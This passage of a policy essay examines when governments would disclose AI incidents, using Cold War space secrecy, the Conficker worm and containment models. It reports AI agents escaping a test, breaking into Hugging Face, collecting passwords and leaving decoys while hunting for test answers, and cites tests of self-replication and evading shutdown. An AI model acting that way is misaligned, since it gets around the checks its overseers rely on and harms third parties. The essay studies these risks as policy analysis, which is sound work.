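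The failed Vanguard launch in December 1957 embarrassed the United States, but eight weeks later Explorer 1 became the first American satellite to reach orbit. Secret government polls from 1960, leaked during that year's presidential election, showed that many people in Britain and France thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space. The polls don't show that American openness about failures caused this view, because the Soviet Union had reached several important milestones first. The Eisenhower administration had refused to publish the polls, so the United States also sometimes hid bad news about its prestige.

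Apollo 13 was a public failure that did not badly damage American prestige. An oxygen tank exploded on the way to the moon in April 1970, and broadcasters followed the crew's return for nearly four days. Several governments, including the Soviet one, offered to help recover the astronauts. In June a review board published its findings, including the embarrassing detail that the tank's heater switches were unsuited to the voltage used at the launch site. People mostly remember the mission as a rescue, partly because the crew survived and the United States had already landed on the moon twice. If the astronauts had died, people might remember it very differently, even with the same openness.

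Openness therefore hurt American prestige in the short run, and later successes restored it. It is harder to say how much openness itself helped, since no comparison separates its effect from that of Apollo reaching the moon. It did make American successes easier to believe, because foreigners had seen the failures too. Some Soviet designers saw the value of openness. In the early 1980s Valentin Glushko, one of the most powerful of them, objected when Mozzhorin wanted to shorten the American entries in an encyclopedia of spaceflight. Glushko thought that playing down Western achievements would diminish Soviet ones.

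Hiding every failure also gives outsiders a reason to suspect one whenever they hear nothing. Suppose they think there is an 80% chance that a secretive country attempts a launch in any given month. Half of its attempts fail, and it announces only successes. In a month without an announcement, the chance that a launch has failed is

0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.2) ≈ 67%,

where 0.4 is the chance of a failed attempt and 0.2 the chance of no attempt. If the country always announced its failures, a quiet month would simply mean that it had launched nothing.

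Western observers of the Soviet programme reasoned in much this way. By 1973 Oberg had collected more than a dozen rumours of lost cosmonauts, including one that a solar flare had knocked a spacecraft into deep space. He concluded that every story of a death in flight was baseless, and writes that such guesses were "almost always far worse than the truth". *Soviet launch failures reviewed (1986)* makes a similar point about uncrewed rockets. Some official American sources listed Soviet failures, but only until mid-1964, after which analysts had to sort the true reports in the aviation press from the false ones.

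Secrecy helped Soviet prestige while the country was ahead in the space race. Siddiqi argues that people who knew little about the programme could believe it was capable of almost anything. After the Americans caught up, Soviet officials needed secrecy to hide how far the programme had fallen behind, and the gap between what they said and what was happening widened.

The leaders who ordered the cover-ups mostly escaped *L*, the extra penalty for having hidden an incident. Nikita Khrushchev, who imposed secrecy after the 1960 explosion, lost power in 1964 and died in 1971. The admissions came under Mikhail Gorbachev, whose policy of openness allowed him to present them as a break with the past. A leader who expects a secret to outlast his time in office will give that penalty little weight, even if his country eventually suffers it.

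### American and Chinese claims about AI

American leaders talk about AI as a measure of national standing, much as their predecessors talked about space. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 said the United States had to win the AI race just as it had won the space race. VOA reports that at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said the country was "proud to be the world leader in superintelligence". He also called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that people had to watch. A president who has said this can admit an accident more easily than a Soviet leader could, because he hasn't claimed that nothing will go wrong.

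In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its leaders don't always stress the competition in front of foreigners. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official account of their meeting in Shenzhen, Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but he doesn't claim that China leads in AI.

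A government that says AI must stay under human control could be embarrassed if a system escaped on its own territory. The embarrassment would be greatest for a government that, like the Soviet one, bases part of its authority on being in control of events. This is an inference from the Soviet case, as no public evidence shows that Beijing has hidden an AI incident to protect its reputation.

A rocket that explodes on the pad shows that its builders can't yet do what they were attempting, whereas an escaped AI agent makes its developer look careless but also technically advanced. Months of admissions by OpenAI evidently didn't stop Trump from claiming to lead the world. A government may even be tempted to boast about a model's surprising capability, in which case it would have a prestige reason to disclose the incident and a security reason to stay silent. Theft of a model's weights is more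 humiliating, though it suggests that the thief considered the model valuable.

### Whether AI failures are harder to hide

Private companies build most frontier models, so people can blame a company for a failure without blaming its country's political system, as Australia did after the Medicare breach. No company could take the blame for an accident at a government laboratory, or for the failure of a model that leaders had personally promoted as a national achievement.

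Foreign customers can also make a cover-up harder, as a Chinese space accident suggests. In February 1996, a new Long March rocket veered off course seconds after launch and crashed near a village. It was carrying a satellite for Intelsat, an international consortium, and American engineers were at the site, so China couldn't pretend the launch had never happened. China reported six deaths, but many foreigners have doubted that figure ever since.

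AI companies have far more outsiders looking at their work than a Soviet design bureau did. Millions of people use their products, and independent researchers and government institutes test them. Outsiders discovered the Hugging Face break-in and the takeover of the German-language wiki, though not the Medicare breach. But outside testers can examine only the models that a developer chooses to share. American satellites photographed the N1, but no satellite can photograph a failed experiment inside a data centre.

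The public is therefore likely to learn about failures of widely used products, but much less likely to learn about failures of internal or military systems. A government can also press a private company to keep quiet, and a company worried about its own reputation may readily agree.

### What prestige adds to security

The Soviet record suggests that prestige usually strengthened and prolonged secrecy that had begun for military reasons. Moscow developed its censorship, closed launch sites and habit of silence to protect missile technology. Concern for its reputation then influenced what the censors suppressed, including failed missions to Venus and a young man's death in a training accident. The record doesn't show how much each motive contributed, and some of what looks like national pride was bureaucratic caution.

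Prestige also gives a government more reason to hide a failure from the public than from a rival's intelligence service. The CIA knew about the R-16 explosion, but this did little visible damage to Soviet standing while the information stayed classified. Still, a government that tells a rival about an accident risks the rival publishing it. American officials sometimes passed such news to the press. NZPA's October 1983 report *Cosmonauts ‘escape death’* attributes its account of a fire or explosion under a crewed Soviet rocket to US intelligence sources.

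Prestige is probably only a modest reason for a government to hide the failure of a private company's ordinary AI product, since outsiders may expose the failure and the company will take much of the blame. It is a stronger reason when the government built the system itself or promoted it as proof of national superiority. Governments build military systems themselves, but they would already have security reasons to hide those failures, so prestige may only rarely change their decision. It is more likely to do so in a civilian showcase project, where warning other states would reveal little of military value but would embarrass the leaders who had taken credit for the project.

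## How silence about an escaped AI system can be mistaken for an attack

Most reasons for silence concern what a government would lose by admitting an incident, but silence is also dangerous if an AI system has escaped into foreign networks. The state that runs those networks may think another government sent the system. This is an example of misattribution, which means blaming an event on the wrong actor or intention, such as taking an accident for a deliberate attack. Avoiding misattribution is part of *B*, the benefit of speaking, and the state the system came from may be the only one able to explain what happened.

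### From detection to response

A state that suffers an intrusion has to detect it, trace its source, judge whether it was deliberate, and choose a response. When defenders first detect an AI agent, it can easily look like the work of a foreign intelligence service. In July 2026, an intruder entered Hugging Face's systems through a malicious dataset, collected passwords, moved between groups of servers over a weekend, and left decoys among its real activity. Hugging Face named two possibilities for the model behind it: a commercial model that someone had tricked into breaking its rules, or an openly available one with no restrictions. Either would have meant a deliberate attack. The actual cause was a test that had gone wrong at another company, a possibility Hugging Face had not named.

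Tracing the intrusion can make the misunderstanding worse. Suppose Chinese analysts trace an agent to a data centre in Virginia. They now know which country it came from but not who, if anyone, sent it. Because intelligence services sometimes work through companies, the analysts may suspect the US government. The best evidence of intent, such as the agent's instructions and the records of the test it was taking, is in the developer's files. A warning is therefore most useful before the victim decides whether the intrusion was deliberate. An explanation given after the victim has retaliated may prevent further retaliation, but it will sound like an excuse and can't undo the harm already done.

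Timing also affects whom a victim suspects. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders entered unclassified Defense Department computers. Some of the traffic passed through the Middle East, and officials suspected Iraq. The intruders were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who helped them, and the United States didn't retaliate before it found them. An AI agent that escaped during a crisis over Taiwan would arouse the same kind of suspicion.

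The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* describes proposals from Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. If an AI system interfered with a nuclear command network, Washington or Beijing might have only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Jiang also fears that automated cyber exchanges could escalate too quickly for people to intervene. If defensive software strikes back automatically, nobody judges intent, and a warning helps only if it arrives in time for someone to stop the software.

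### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how American officials and analysts handled such a case in a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND ran the two-hour exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with 50 players in all. Seventeen were current or former US government officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Analysts were the majority in the first three groups, and the fourth was all current or former officials. The players played senior members of the National Security Council who had to advise the president.

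In the first half of the exercise, a huge cyberattack hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and there were reports of similar attacks around the world. Nobody told the players who was responsible. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and had begun to take over factories.

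All four groups discussed whether China was behind the attack, and their advice depended on the answer. If China was responsible, players said, the attack was an act of war, and the United States should act to prevent Chinese moves in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If it was a rogue AI, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation. They found some measures that made sense whoever was to blame, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

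Uncertainty about further attacks made the players favour more aggressive responses. They asked for better ways to identify an agent's owner and to tell an accident from an intentional attack. After learning about the rogue agents, every group considered international cooperation, including with China, vital, and players wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance. One group pointed out that the agents might have compromised ordinary telecommunications, so the two governments would need a line they could trust.

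The exercise is good evidence that the same damage can lead the same people towards war or cooperation, depending on whom they blame. It is weaker evidence about the effect of a warning, because no foreign government in the scenario came forward to explain. The players learned the truth from the organisers and had no reason to doubt it. The attack was also far worse than anything AI agents did in 2026, and RAND's designers had built the scenario around a loss of control.

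### Misinterpretation as an official reason for warnings

Shortly before the September 2026 summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York and proposed that their presidents discuss a notification system, according to *US and China propose hotline to de-escalate AI threats*, a Tom's Hardware article relaying Reuters. Each country could use the system to warn the other about rogue AI anywhere in the world, and to say when one of its own autonomous systems had done something the other might mistake for an attack.

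Two experts have warned that a government could mistake an AI system's actions for a deliberate attack by another state. Zilan Qian of GovAI, a think tank, told Channel 4 News that if an American agent hacked a Chinese website, or the reverse, the two governments would need a way to convince each other that "it's not us intentionally hacking your critical infrastructure". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called the prospect of such an incident "really terrifying", because two countries that distrust each other wouldn't know whether a model had failed or someone had acted deliberately.

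Governments can make such proposals for other reasons, such as wanting to look responsible before a summit. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) also points out that the meeting ended without a formal AI agreement. Still, the proposal shows that American and Chinese officials considered misinterpretation serious enough to put before their presidents, even though they disagreed about chips and about slowing AI development.

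### What makes a claim of accident credible

A government that had ordered an attack would also call it an accident, so the victim has to ask whether an innocent government would behave differently. Suppose the victim thinks there is an even chance that the intrusion was deliberate. It expects an innocent government to send a detailed warning before anyone discovers the intrusion half the time, and otherwise to plead accident only after being caught. It expects an attacker to send an early warning just 5% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is then

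- after an early warning, 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.50) ≈ 9%
- after a late plea, 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.50) ≈ 66%.

If innocent governments warned 90% of the time, a victim that got no warning and only later heard the incident was an accident would be about 90% sure it had been attacked. These numbers are invented, but silence does look more suspicious as honest warnings become more common.

An early warning is persuasive evidence that an incident is not an attack, because an attacker who sent one would give up the advantage of surprise. OpenAI gave no such warning in July and identified itself only after Hugging Face had gone public. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, still said that "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent", as The Record reported. But OpenAI was another American company and was cooperating with his own, so he had more reason to assume good intent than a general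 would have when judging a rival state.

Technical evidence lets the victim check the sender's account against its own records, ideally against details it hasn't published. Even honest accounts may not match at first. The Record noticed that OpenAI initially described a break-in using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, while Hugging Face described a malicious dataset. Hugging Face's first notice also didn't name Artifactory, where the agents had escaped, which Fortune took as a sign that the full picture depended heavily on details from OpenAI. Two friendly companies could resolve such differences in a few days, but rival governments might each conclude that the other was lying.

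Matching records prove where an agent came from and how it got in, but not that nobody ordered the intrusion. A state that had ordered it would also have accurate records, and would need to falsify only the instructions. Evidence of intent therefore has to come partly from what the agent did. The agents in July were looking for answers to a test, which a spy would have little reason to steal. Outside reviewers can also help. In addition to METR and Redwood Research, OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done. All three are American, so Beijing would probably want its own engineers to compare the records.

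A government's help in removing an escaped agent is more convincing if an attacker would lose something by giving the same help. If the government hands over the addresses, hijacked accounts and stolen passwords the agent is using, the victim can lock the agent out. An attacker that did this would lose its own access. Offering to send engineers into the victim's network would instead raise suspicion, because it could look like a second attempt to get in.

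A foreign victim can partly see when a government shuts down its AI agents. If the government tells the victim it will shut them down at noon and the activity stops at noon, the victim knows it is talking to someone who controls those machines. This alone doesn't show innocence, since an attacker could stop too, perhaps because it already had what it wanted. Halting the whole project would be more persuasive but, like any pause, hard for other states to verify.

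The government sending the warning may not know the whole truth either. Sisson points out that an autonomous system might malfunction, exceed its instructions or be under someone else's control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise in which players faced unclear intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory and then found signs of foreign interference. A government in that position should say that it did not order the intrusion and is still investigating, which it can do honestly within hours. If it declares the event an accident and later discovers that a foreign hacker had taken over the agent, its next warning will be harder to believe.

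### The Norwegian rocket of January 1995

Even an honest, early warning is useless if it doesn't reach the people who need it. On 21 December 1994, Norway's foreign ministry sent a note to the embassies in Oslo about three research rockets that Norway planned to launch from Andøya, on its northern coast, between 15 January and 10 February. One was a four-stage Black Brant XII, built with the US space agency NASA to study the northern lights. The ministry listed the areas of sea where the rocket's stages would fall, asked the diplomats to inform their governments, and added that no reply was necessary, so Norway couldn't tell from the lack of replies whether the message had arrived.

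Russian early-warning radars detected the Norwegian rocket when it took off on 25 January. David Hoffman of The Washington Post wrote that the letter announcing the launch had got lost in the Russian bureaucracy and never reached the radar crews, although earlier notices had (reprinted in Roberts, 1998, *NATO Expansion*, a speech to the US Senate). Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, but none as big as this one, which resembled an American submarine-launched missile. Such a missile could have hit Russia's submarine bases on the Kola Peninsula within five or six minutes. The radar operators risked trouble for raising a false alarm, but they also feared that the threat was real, so they reported an unidentified missile. The general on duty passed the alert on.

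Accounts differ about what happened next. According to Hoffman, the alert activated the nuclear briefcases of President Boris Yeltsin, his defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, and the three men followed the rocket's flight while talking by phone. Yeltsin said publicly that he had used his briefcase for the first time. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age.

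Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, disagrees in Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020). He thinks the alarm probably never reached Yeltsin that day, and that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for him afterwards. He says Russia's system wasn't designed to launch in response to a single missile, and rates the danger at about 3 out of 10. The Kremlin, embarrassed by the war in Chechnya, may have publicised the alert to remind the West of its nuclear power. PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* notes that Russia has never officially disclosed the details. The confusion also spread to the press. According to the Oslo Nuclear Project, a research group at the University of Oslo, a Russian media report claimed that the military had shot a missile down, which shocked Norwegian officials who knew they had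 given notice.

The incident is therefore poor evidence that a missing letter nearly started a nuclear war, but it supports the narrower lesson that a warning has to reach the person who will judge the event. Sokolov, the commander of the radar forces, said afterwards that "we were not informed". The letter's disappearance may not fully explain the alarm, because the rocket was also unusually large. Someone in Moscow may have filed the letter without noticing that this launch would look different on radar. The letter gave the number of stages but was mostly about where they would fall into the sea, whereas a useful warning describes what the event will look like to the recipient.

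When an AI agent escapes, the person who needs the warning is probably an analyst at a national cyber-defence centre or a duty officer at a military command. A message to an embassy might take days to reach them, and OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach sat unread in a public inbox for almost 36 hours. The sender should ask for confirmation that the right person has read the warning. Norway had five weeks to deliver its notice, but a government won't know in advance when an AI agent will escape, so the two states have to agree beforehand on how a warning will reach the right person. An existing channel may not be enough. BOL News' *US-China military AI race raises alarm over nuclear escalation* reports that experts doubt how well the current military channel between Washington and Beijing would work in a fast-moving crisis.

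### Small events and events that nobody may trace

A government might reasonably argue that most escapes are too minor to start a crisis. If an agent tries a few passwords on a public website and fails, the owner will probably ignore it or call the police. If warned, a foreign government would learn that an American or Chinese system had been in its networks, which it might never have discovered otherwise.

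The earlier figures partly support this. A detailed early warning left the victim with a 9% suspicion of a deliberate attack, against 66% after a late plea. But a warning always identifies the source, whereas silence exposes the government to suspicion only if the victim traces the intrusion. Silence therefore creates less suspicion on average if the chance of being traced is below

0.09 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 14%.

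Below that point a government has reason to keep quiet even if it cares only about avoiding a false accusation.

However, governments may badly underestimate the chance of being traced. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher in Germany, found evidence months later that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts on 13 May and used them to send strange files to its servers. Tom Hegel of the security company SentinelOne said the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee". OpenAI had disclosed part of the episode, but the researchers thought the probing went further than its report described. OpenAI has acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders reported them. Once one incident is public, investigators know what to look for and can more easily identify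 older intrusions that seemed untraceable.

A victim that can't trace an intrusion may blame the wrong country. For example, Beijing might suspect Taiwan of an intrusion by an escaped American AI agent. Washington would then have to choose between admitting the truth late and letting a partner take the blame.

The amount of damage is also a poor measure of how alarming an event will look. The researchers who studied the May activity found no evidence of a successful breach, but the activity looked like an attempt to map Hugging Face's network for weak points. Such probing is a nuisance on a dataset platform, but in a power grid or a nuclear command network it would look like preparation for an attack, even if it did no harm. A government that waited for damage before sending a warning would therefore wait too long. A better threshold is whether the activity involved a system on Jiang's list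 of those that need special protection, which includes nuclear command, energy, finance and healthcare. A government could stay silent about a failed login on a public website with little risk of being misunderstood, provided it had checked that its AI agents hadn't gone anywhere else.

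## When a spreading AI system makes disclosure worth its costs

An explanation may persuade a foreign government not to retaliate, but it doesn't stop the AI system. OpenAI was able to halt its agents in July 2026 without foreign help, apparently because the models behind them still ran on its own machines. If an AI system had instead copied its weights to servers in other countries and kept running there, a government would need other states to remove the copies, and they couldn't act on an incident they didn't know about. Their help counts toward *B*, the benefit of speaking, and it may be large enough to outweigh all the costs of admitting the incident.

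### What only foreign governments and companies can do

Most of the work of stopping an AI system abroad falls to the authorities and companies of the countries it has reached. They can

- remove its copies by shutting down or wiping the servers they run on
- close the accounts it uses to rent computing power, and block its payments
- preserve the records that show where else it has gone
- protect likely targets by changing stolen passwords and repairing the flaws it uses.

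Deleting copies of a spreading AI system can conflict with tracing them. A hosting company that wipes a server immediately may destroy the only record of where the next copy went. The company needs advice on what to save first, and the system's developer or the developer's government is most likely to know.

The home government could break into the foreign servers and remove the copies itself, but the other state might mistake this second intrusion for an attack. It could also approach foreign companies without involving their governments. Some would help and others would demand a court order, but all would ask why they should cut off a paying customer.

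Foreign help also carries a risk, because a government that removes a copy of a frontier model can keep one. If Washington told Beijing which Chinese servers held a leading American model, Beijing could seize weights that its spies might otherwise have had to steal. This is a good reason to hesitate before telling a rival, but it weakens the longer the copies run on Chinese servers, because Chinese investigators or criminals may find them anyway.

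In a RAND paper of November 2025, Vermeer, a co-author of the report on the Robot Insurgency exercise, examined whether the United States acting alone could counter a rogue AI that had spread globally. He considered three measures that might in theory work worldwide at short notice: setting off nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere to destroy electronics, shutting down the global internet, and using specialised AI built to fight the rogue system. According to a summary, Deep News' *No "Ultimate Weapon" Against AI?* (2025), none is reliable. The explosions could provoke nuclear retaliation, and shutting down the internet completely would be nearly impossible without devastating the economy. The specialised AI would have to enter foreign networks, probably without permission. The paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, so it doesn't show that cooperation would work, but it suggests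 that a government has no good substitute for it.

### Whether AI systems can spread and persist

There appears to be no public record of an AI system copying itself across the internet and surviving its developer's attempts to stop it. The evidence that one could do so comes mainly from tests.

In April 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of tests that divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights, starting the copy on another machine, and keeping it running. For 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, the best of the five models tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. With the hardest versions of the tasks, the number fell to nine groups. The models struggled to pass identity checks and to make copies that would last, and the institute concluded that none was yet a credible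 threat.

By December 2025 the institute was reporting success rates of about 60% for the best models on its self-replication tests, up from about 5% in 2023. It still thought a real attempt would probably fail, and it had not seen a model try to copy itself unprompted.

Success on separate tasks can make a model look more capable than it is, since a system that spreads has to manage all of them. If each of the four parts worked 60% of the time, independently of the others, the whole sequence would work

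0.6⁴ ≈ 13%

of the time. But a developer may run many agents at once, and only one has to succeed. With ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success would be about 75%. Agents built on the same model tend to fail at the same point, so the true figure would probably be lower.

The institute's results also predate 2026 models, such as Claude Mythos Preview, which are better at breaking into networks. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues list evidence that AI systems can copy their weights to external servers and get around shutdown mechanisms. Some of this evidence comes from controlled experiments, which show what a system can do under favourable conditions but not how often it would do so elsewhere.

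The largest AI models would have difficulty spreading because of their size. They need many expensive chips working together, and most of these chips are in data centres whose owners bill customers and monitor how they use the machines. A large model could therefore run undetected in far fewer places than a computer virus can. Smaller models can run on a single powerful computer, though, and they are improving too.

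Most incidents so far have not needed foreign help with containment. Gomez and colleagues sorted ten incidents and scenarios by the international response they called for: coordination, an alert or support at most, or none. They judged that five called for coordination, but that the one they classed as loss of control, which involved an autonomous agent, needed only an alert.

### The Conficker worm

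No AI system is known to have spread in this way, so the best guide to cross-border containment is a much simpler program, the Conficker worm. A worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another. Conficker appeared in November 2008 and exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a repair weeks earlier, but many computer owners had not installed it.

Each day the worm used a formula to generate 250 internet addresses, and infected computers checked in with some of them. The worm's unknown author needed to control only one of these addresses to send the computers new instructions. Researchers soon worked out the formula, so they could register each day's addresses before the author did.

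The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security that draws on interviews with 15 members, describes how this effort grew. Until February 2009, a small security firm had been registering hundreds of addresses a day, largely at its own expense. That month, Microsoft, security researchers, the FBI and the companies that run .com and other common address endings met in Atlanta with ICANN, the organisation that coordinates the internet's naming system. Antivirus companies and universities also took part. ICANN waived its registration fees, which it had never been asked to do for such a purpose.

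A second version of the worm also used addresses ending in .cn, which only China could block. The group expected difficulty and made its request with great care, but Chinese authorities agreed quickly once a public holiday was over. According to some analysts, they even took over addresses that already had owners, without investigating first. But China collected the data on its infected machines itself, and attempts to share data between China and the United States caused conflict in the group.

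Conficker's author responded to the blocking with new versions. Four days after the group went public, researchers identified one that could receive updates in another way. A later version generated 50,000 addresses a day under the domain endings of more than 100 countries, and the group had less than three weeks to contact all of those countries' registries. *Conficker Summary and Review* (Piscitello, 2010), ICANN's own chronology, records that some of ICANN's contact details were wrong and that some national registries refused to block anything without a court order. Because the list of addresses changed daily, waiting even one day for a court order could hamper the response.

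Most countries cooperated nonetheless, and the group blocked every address on 1 April 2009, the day the new version was due to start using them. But nearly a million computers had received the new version, some because the group had overlooked two or three addresses in March. Infected machines could also pass updates directly to one another, and in April somebody installed fake antivirus software this way.

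The worst failure was in removing the worm. A year after it appeared, between five and thirteen million computers were still infected with one of its first two versions, and some members called the clean-up an "absolute failure".

In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) used records of infected machines contacting the blocked addresses to compare how long Conficker infections lasted in 62 countries. Nearly a million computers remained infected after six years. In the median country, the number fell by 37% a year after its peak. Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had national programmes to notify owners and help them clean their machines, but these had no visible effect on the speed of removal. Internet providers may have decided that removing a worm that no one controlled wasn't worth the expense. That was probably a mistake, because about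 15% of the addresses infected with GameoverZeus, a newer and more dangerous program, also had Conficker.

Cutting the worm off from its author's instructions required help from a few hundred organisations, while removing it depended on millions of computer owners. Stopping a large AI model is more like cutting off the instructions, because a limited number of data centres could run it. Stopping a small model that works on ordinary computers would be more like removing the worm, and a warning to governments might remove very few copies.

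The case is also limited as evidence about disclosure, because nobody knew who had written Conficker and so nobody had to confess. The group therefore risked little by asking China for help. Governments did much less than companies, and one member summed up Washington's part as "zero involvement, zero activity, zero knowledge". Conficker's author also seems to have given up after April 2009, perhaps because of the attention. An AI system might keep looking for new routes, and some foreign partners might stop helping while it was still spreading. By late 2009 some national registries were already saying they would stop blocking addresses for the newest version of Conficker.

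China has since prepared for AI emergencies, at least on paper. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Official guidelines set out four levels of severity and four phases of response, and a government-backed framework calls for collaboration against loss of control. The guidelines mostly concern companies' services in China, so they don't show how Beijing would respond to a request from Washington, though they do suggest that someone there would know how to act on it.

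### A model of containment

A simple model shows when foreign help makes the difference between growth and decline. Suppose that the number of copies grows at a rate *g* a day if nobody removes any, and that authorities who are trying to remove copies do so at a rate *r* a day. Let *h* be the share of copies in the home country and *f* the share in other states that have received a warning. The number of copies then changes each day at the rate

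*g* − *r*(*h* + *f*).

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. Take *g* = 0.20, *r* = 0.30 and *h* = 0.5. If the government tells nobody, the number grows at

0.20 − 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.05 a day,

and doubles in 14 days. If it warns states that hold another 40% of the copies, the rate becomes

0.20 − 0.30 × 0.9 = −0.07 a day,

and the number halves in 10 days.

| Speed of spread | Home country acts alone | Warned states help (*f* = 0.4) |
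|---|---|---|
| Slow (*g* = 0.10) | Halves in 14 days | Halves in 4 days |
| Medium (*g* = 0.20) | Doubles in 14 days | Halves in 10 days |
| Fast (*g* = 0.40) | Doubles in 3 days | Doubles in 5 days |

Foreign help changes the outcome only in the middle row. When the system spreads slowly, the home country can contain it alone, and help just speeds up the work. When it spreads fast, the number of copies would still grow at a rate of 0.10 a day even if every country removed them at a rate of 0.30 a day. A warning would then give other states a little more time to protect their networks, but it wouldn't contain the system.

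Holding the shares constant in the model is optimistic, because as authorities remove copies, a growing share of those left will be in places where nobody is looking for them. Suppose instead that new copies keep arriving in the original proportions, so that 10% of them land in states that do nothing. After a warning, the total would fall by about a quarter over nine days and then rise again, eventually doubling about every 16 days, compared with about every five days without a warning. Warning most of the affected states therefore gives the government more time, which it would have to use to get the rest to act.

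Another assumption may make a warning look more useful than it is. In the model, states that receive no warning remove no copies, but real victims often notice an intruder, as Hugging Face did. If the unwarned states that hold 40% of the copies removed them at a rate of 0.10 a day, the total number of copies would grow at only 0.01 a day even if the government stayed silent, and would take 69 days to double.

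The removal rate is the most uncertain number. In the median country, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37% a year, halving in about a year and a half, but this was the net effect of removals and new infections. Data-centre operators should be much faster at removal than home users, but nobody has tested how much faster. Asghari and colleagues also warn that constant rates may be acceptable over a few weeks but not over several years, so the model suits only the early stage of an incident.

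### When the benefit outweighs the cost

The government still has to set this help against *A*, the cost of admitting the incident. For a spreading system, *B* is mainly the extra harm that silence would cause. With *p* again as the chance of discovery and *L* as the penalty for concealment, disclosure is the better choice if

*A*(1 − *p*) < *B* + *pL*.

Suppose, again for illustration, that *A* = 10 and *L* = 4. If *p*, the chance that others will find out, is 0.5, the left side is 5 and the penalty term on the right is 2, so the government should disclose the incident if *B* exceeds 3. If *p* is 0.9, the left side falls to 1 and the penalty term rises to 3.6, so the government should disclose even if its warning would help nobody. With these values of *A* and *L*, the same is true whenever *p* is above about 0.71.

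As a system spreads, *p* rises as well as *B*, because each new copy gives investigators another chance to trace the system to its origin. If they have a 1% chance of tracing any one copy, independently of the others, their chance of tracing at least one is about 10% with 10 copies and 63% with 100. A secret that a government could probably keep at first may therefore be likely to come out a few weeks later.

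The government's estimate of *B* may also be too low, because much of the harm from silence falls on foreigners. A government that cares only about its own citizens will count that harm only if it expects retaliation, claims for compensation or attacks that come back across its border. Silence can therefore look better to the government even when disclosure would be better for the world.

### What delay does

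In the medium case above, if the government stays silent for two weeks, the number of copies grows from 100 to 200. If it then issues its warning, the number takes another 10 days to fall back to 100. Each week of silence therefore adds about five days of clean-up on top of the week itself.

Delay also changes the decision. Suppose that with 100 copies running, a warning would prevent harm worth 2 over the following month. With *p* at 0.5, the threshold is 3, so the government keeps quiet. But the preventable harm doubles whenever the number of copies does, so it passes 3 after just over eight days, and the government now has to admit the incident. It still bears the full cost, *A*, and it has about 150 copies to remove instead of 100 and probably some penalty for being late. It should have disclosed the incident on the first day, but it looked only a month ahead while the system was still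 spreading.

In the first days, a government may not know how fast the system is spreading, and it can reasonably argue for measuring this before warning other states. If the spread is slow, the home country can deal with it and avoid the drawbacks of a warning. Three days of measurement would increase the number of copies by about 16% in the medium case, which may be acceptable in exchange for better information. But in the fast case the number would more than double, and the government can't know in advance which case it faces.

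Real outbreaks can spread faster than any of these examples. On the day before Conficker took off, the research institute SRI counted about 3,000 infected computers an hour probing its sensors. Fifteen hours after the number began to rise, it was 115,000, which means it had doubled about every three hours. No worm can keep up that pace for long, but if this one had, the number would have doubled about 12 times while OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach went unread.

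An AI system would probably spread more slowly than Conficker did, because model weights are large files and suitable machines are scarce. But officials may also be slow to recognise what is happening. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect loss of control to emerge gradually. Their highest warning level describes large-scale harm with few options left for containment. If a government waits until then to ask for help, other states will be least able to provide it.

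### Stolen models and unexpected capabilities

Foreign help usually matters less after a theft of weights. A stolen model doesn't spread by itself, and if a foreign state has it, no other state can remove the copy. Allies can still protect their networks and watch for attacks, so *B* isn't zero, but it consists of protection and not containment. Theft is also easier to hide. If *p* is only 0.2, with *A* and *L* as before, *B* has to exceed

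10 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 4 = 7.2

before disclosure is the better choice.

Whether a government should disclose the theft of a model can depend on who stole it. A criminal group may run the model on rented servers in several countries, where police could seize them. That is much closer to the case of an escaped system, and a warning to those countries could end the danger. If the thief publishes the weights, people can copy them faster than any authority can remove them. Hiding the theft then achieves little, and a warning can do no more than help defenders prepare.

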